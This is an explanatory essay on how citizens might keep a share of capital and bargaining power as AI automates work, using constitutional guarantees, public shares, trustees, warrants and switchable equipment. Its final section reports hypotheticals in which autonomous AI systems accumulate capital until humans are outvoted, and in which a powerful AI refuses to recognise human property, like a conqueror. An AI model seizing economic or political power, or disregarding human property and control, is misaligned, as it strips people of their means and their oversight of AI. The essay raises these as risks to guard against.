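An amendment to the US Constitution must be proposed by a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress or by a convention, and then approved by 38 of the 50 states. Thirteen states could therefore block either the adoption or the repeal of a clause guaranteeing the payments, which is why such a clause is easiest to pass before opinion divides over it. The clause has to protect the payments as well as the fund. Alaska's constitution, for example, protects the principal of the state's fund but leaves the dividend to legislators.

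Voting shares help even when the public owns much less than half of a company. If a company's rules require 75 per cent of the votes for major changes, a stake of just over 25 per cent can block a plan to move its best assets elsewhere. Trammell and Ho suggest that new kinds of shares could give minority owners more such vetoes. Millidge doubts that these rights would be worth much, because managers know far more about a company than its investors do, and AI managers would also think and act faster. A reader on LessWrong replied that owners would not be at a disadvantage if they had loyal AI systems that were equally capable. The value of the vote would then depend on whether ordinary shareholders could get advice as good as the managers had.

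Trustees can slow down a hostile government. If a fund has nine trustees and one is replaced every two years, a government needs at least eight years to appoint a majority. A legislature can get around this by abolishing the board or adding seats, unless the constitution protects the board. Trustees need oversight too, so the law should let any recipient sue them for breaking the fund's rules.

Spreading capital across countries makes losses smaller and more frequent but does little to change their expected size. A fund that keeps everything in one country with a 1 per cent chance each year of seizing it risks losing everything at once. If the fund divides its capital equally among ten such countries, it has nearly a 10 per cent chance each year of losing something, but usually only a tenth. Conflict makes these risks rise together. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian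 central bank's reserves in 2022, although Russia had divided the money among several countries. Holding assets abroad also doesn't stop the fund's own government from keeping the income.

All of these safeguards need independent courts and police who enforce their rulings. Trammell and Ho therefore imagine a form of universal basic capital that gives each citizen valuable equipment they can switch off. If the government or the companies stopped paying, people could shut down some of the machines, as workers can now withhold their labour. They offer this as a thought experiment and warn that devices for shutting down critical infrastructure would carry immense risks.

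The switch restores bargaining power only if the equipment citizens control is hard to replace. If a data centre earns $1 million a day and replacing that equipment takes 30 days, switching it off costs the operator $30 million. If the operator can bypass the switch within an hour, it costs about $42,000. Giving citizens too much power would be as bad as giving them too little, because one person who could shut down a hospital's electricity could demand a ransom, and a hacker who gained control of the switches could shut down the country. Requiring thousands of owners to agree would reduce both dangers but make the switch slower to use.

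Trammell and Patel make the related argument that people might lose the power that comes from being needed for production but keep the power that comes from being able to destroy things. They compare this to how people once stayed fit through physical work and, when that work disappeared, went to the gym instead. They hope for arrangements that give people enough power to demand a say in the laws but not enough to devastate the world, though nobody has designed one in detail.

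### Acting while workers still have leverage

Strikes will lose their power to pressure owners before most people lose their jobs, as the wage bargain showed. If a reform would cost owners 30 and a long strike would cost them 40, they have a reason to accept the reform. Once machines can do half of the strikers' work, the strike costs only 20, which is less than the reform, so owners can wait for it to end.

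In the example above from Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people who could rarely threaten revolt did better by demanding the vote, worth 50 a year, than by demanding payments worth 24. By the same reasoning, workers with temporary leverage should prefer shares, votes and legal protections to a higher benefit that the next government could cut.

Speed matters for the same reason. If workers keep their bargaining power for only ten more years, issuing new shares to the public at 2 per cent a year would give it 18 per cent of each company by then, whereas a single levy would transfer the full stake at once.

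Drago and Laine doubt that legislatures will act. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which found that every large reduction in inequality followed total war, revolution, the collapse of a state or a pandemic. Japan's capital levy after the Second World War fits that pattern. Norway's oil fund is a more hopeful precedent, because the state claimed the oil before private owners had it. A government could do the same with assets it still controls, such as public land for data centres and permits to use it, even if it could not take shares in existing companies.

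A law that promises to transfer shares only after wages collapse would avoid discouraging investment now, but a later legislature could repeal it just when workers had lost their leverage. Companies could instead give the public warrants now, which are rights to new shares if a company's value passes a set level. For example, a company worth $100 billion might owe the public half of its shares if it became worth $1 trillion. Citizens could then enforce the contract in court without a new law. The warrants would have to cover any company the owners moved the business to, and investors in risky start-ups would still count them as a cost.

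Another approach is to make workers' bargaining power last longer. Drago and Laine want inventors to build technology that keeps people economically useful. Trammell and Patel think it is hopeless to try to keep workers necessary permanently. Even so, a ten-year delay would help if a country used it to transfer ownership.

### If AI systems own capital or property rights fail

So far the owners have been people, but AI systems might one day own capital themselves. Growiec and colleagues point out that it makes no difference to domestic households whether autonomous AI or foreigners collect the gains. If capital earns 100 and AI systems keep 60, people have 40 to share, however equally they divide it.

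*Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses giving AI systems legal rights, such as owning themselves and making contracts, instead of trying to keep them under control. Such systems could earn money and save nearly all of it. Suppose they begin with 1 per cent of all capital, all capital earns 10 per cent a year, and AI systems save 95 per cent of their income while people save 20 per cent. The AI systems would own half of all capital after about 65 years. People's capital would have more than tripled by then, so they need not be poor, but they could no longer outvote the AI owners.

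Millidge would prevent this by forbidding AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without human control. He believes there is little commercial reason to build them. Readers on LessWrong disagreed, arguing that an AI system that can pursue a goal for years is more useful than one that can't. One reader also saw nothing wrong with sharing the future peacefully with AI systems that deserve moral concern. A law against AI systems owning property would be hard to enforce if an AI system could run a company whose human owner did whatever it advised.

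As long as people control the government, they can tax capital that AI systems own and pay themselves a dividend from it. Millidge expects human political power to outlast human economic power, and thinks growing welfare states will probably pass a large surplus on to people who no longer work. But one reader objected that a very powerful AI system might refuse to recognise human property, as conquerors have often refused to recognise the property of people they defeated. Share certificates, constitutional rights and holdings abroad would then be worthless. Switches would help only if the AI system could not disable them. Households would depend on people having kept control of the AI systems, which no division of shares can ensure.
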